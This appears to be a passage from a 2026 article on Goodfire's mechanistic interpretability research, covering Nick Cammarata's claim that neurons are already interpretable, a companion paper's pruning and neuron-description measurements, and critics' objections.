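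By February 2026 the company's staff were more guarded in public. According to the notes for a podcast with two of them, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, dictionary features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. But that same month Goodfire described training a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, so it was still making dictionaries about half a year after it stopped releasing them. A loss of interest therefore can't explain why the releases stopped, though it could help explain why they haven't resumed.

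### The argument that neurons are already readable

The clearest sign of a change of mind came in October 2026, when Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had misread the evidence. He thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in early models, and that researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second model to untangle it.

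Cammarata helped produce some of the evidence for superposition. A famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In 2019 he and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if it were stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it.

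He blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer mostly on the model's design. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with more recent design improvements, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This held across a 300-fold range of model sizes. The smaller models had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, whereas superposition should produce neurons that mix unrelated things.

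Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be a concept that grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

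A companion paper gives measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input $x$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of weights, and SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. If $g \cdot x$ is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when $u \cdot x$ is 2 and about −5.7 when $u \cdot x$ is −2.

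Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts each time the model ran, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. The model therefore seems to depend mainly on a small share of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

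They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were any use:

- A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
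- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are more convincing. Random text is an easy alternative to rule out, as unrelated features were in Goodfire's tests of its Llama labels. The pruning result shows that few activations matter at a time, which makes the model easier to study, but it doesn't show that anyone can understand them.

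### What the critics dispute

The essay got an enthusiastic response online, but several researchers objected to it. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and said the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field.

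Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they measure different things. Someone could know the main function of almost every neuron without knowing how millions of them together produce a plan or a lie. Tigges and colleagues do trace how neurons influence each other, but mainly to work out what each one does.

Another objection concerns the text Goodfire used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers want interpretability most for behaviour that nobody expected, so results on familiar text may not tell them much. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should have to predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

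An average can hide these cases. In the example above, the loss would also rise from 2 to 2.058 if pruning left the loss unchanged on 99 tokens out of 100 and made the model about 330 times less likely to predict the other one correctly. If the unusual tokens mattered most for safety, a rise of 2.9% would be a poor guide to what the pruning had removed. Reporting the loss separately for different kinds of text would show whether this had happened.

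Cammarata could be right without Goodfire's dictionaries being wrong. The dictionaries apply to the residual stream, where there is no reason to expect individual numbers to be meaningful, while the new results are about neurons inside the layers. A researcher who wants to know what the model represents at a given point may still need a dictionary or a classifier. But the argument makes building new dictionaries look like a worse use of time, especially to a company whose own researchers are making that argument.

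The neuron work is also evidence against a purely commercial explanation of what Goodfire publishes. According to The Information, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during the talks with OpenAI. Goodfire published that research anyway, along with an atlas that lets anyone browse the neurons of an open model. The publicity may well have been worth more to the company than secrecy, but publishing also gave outside researchers access to the results.
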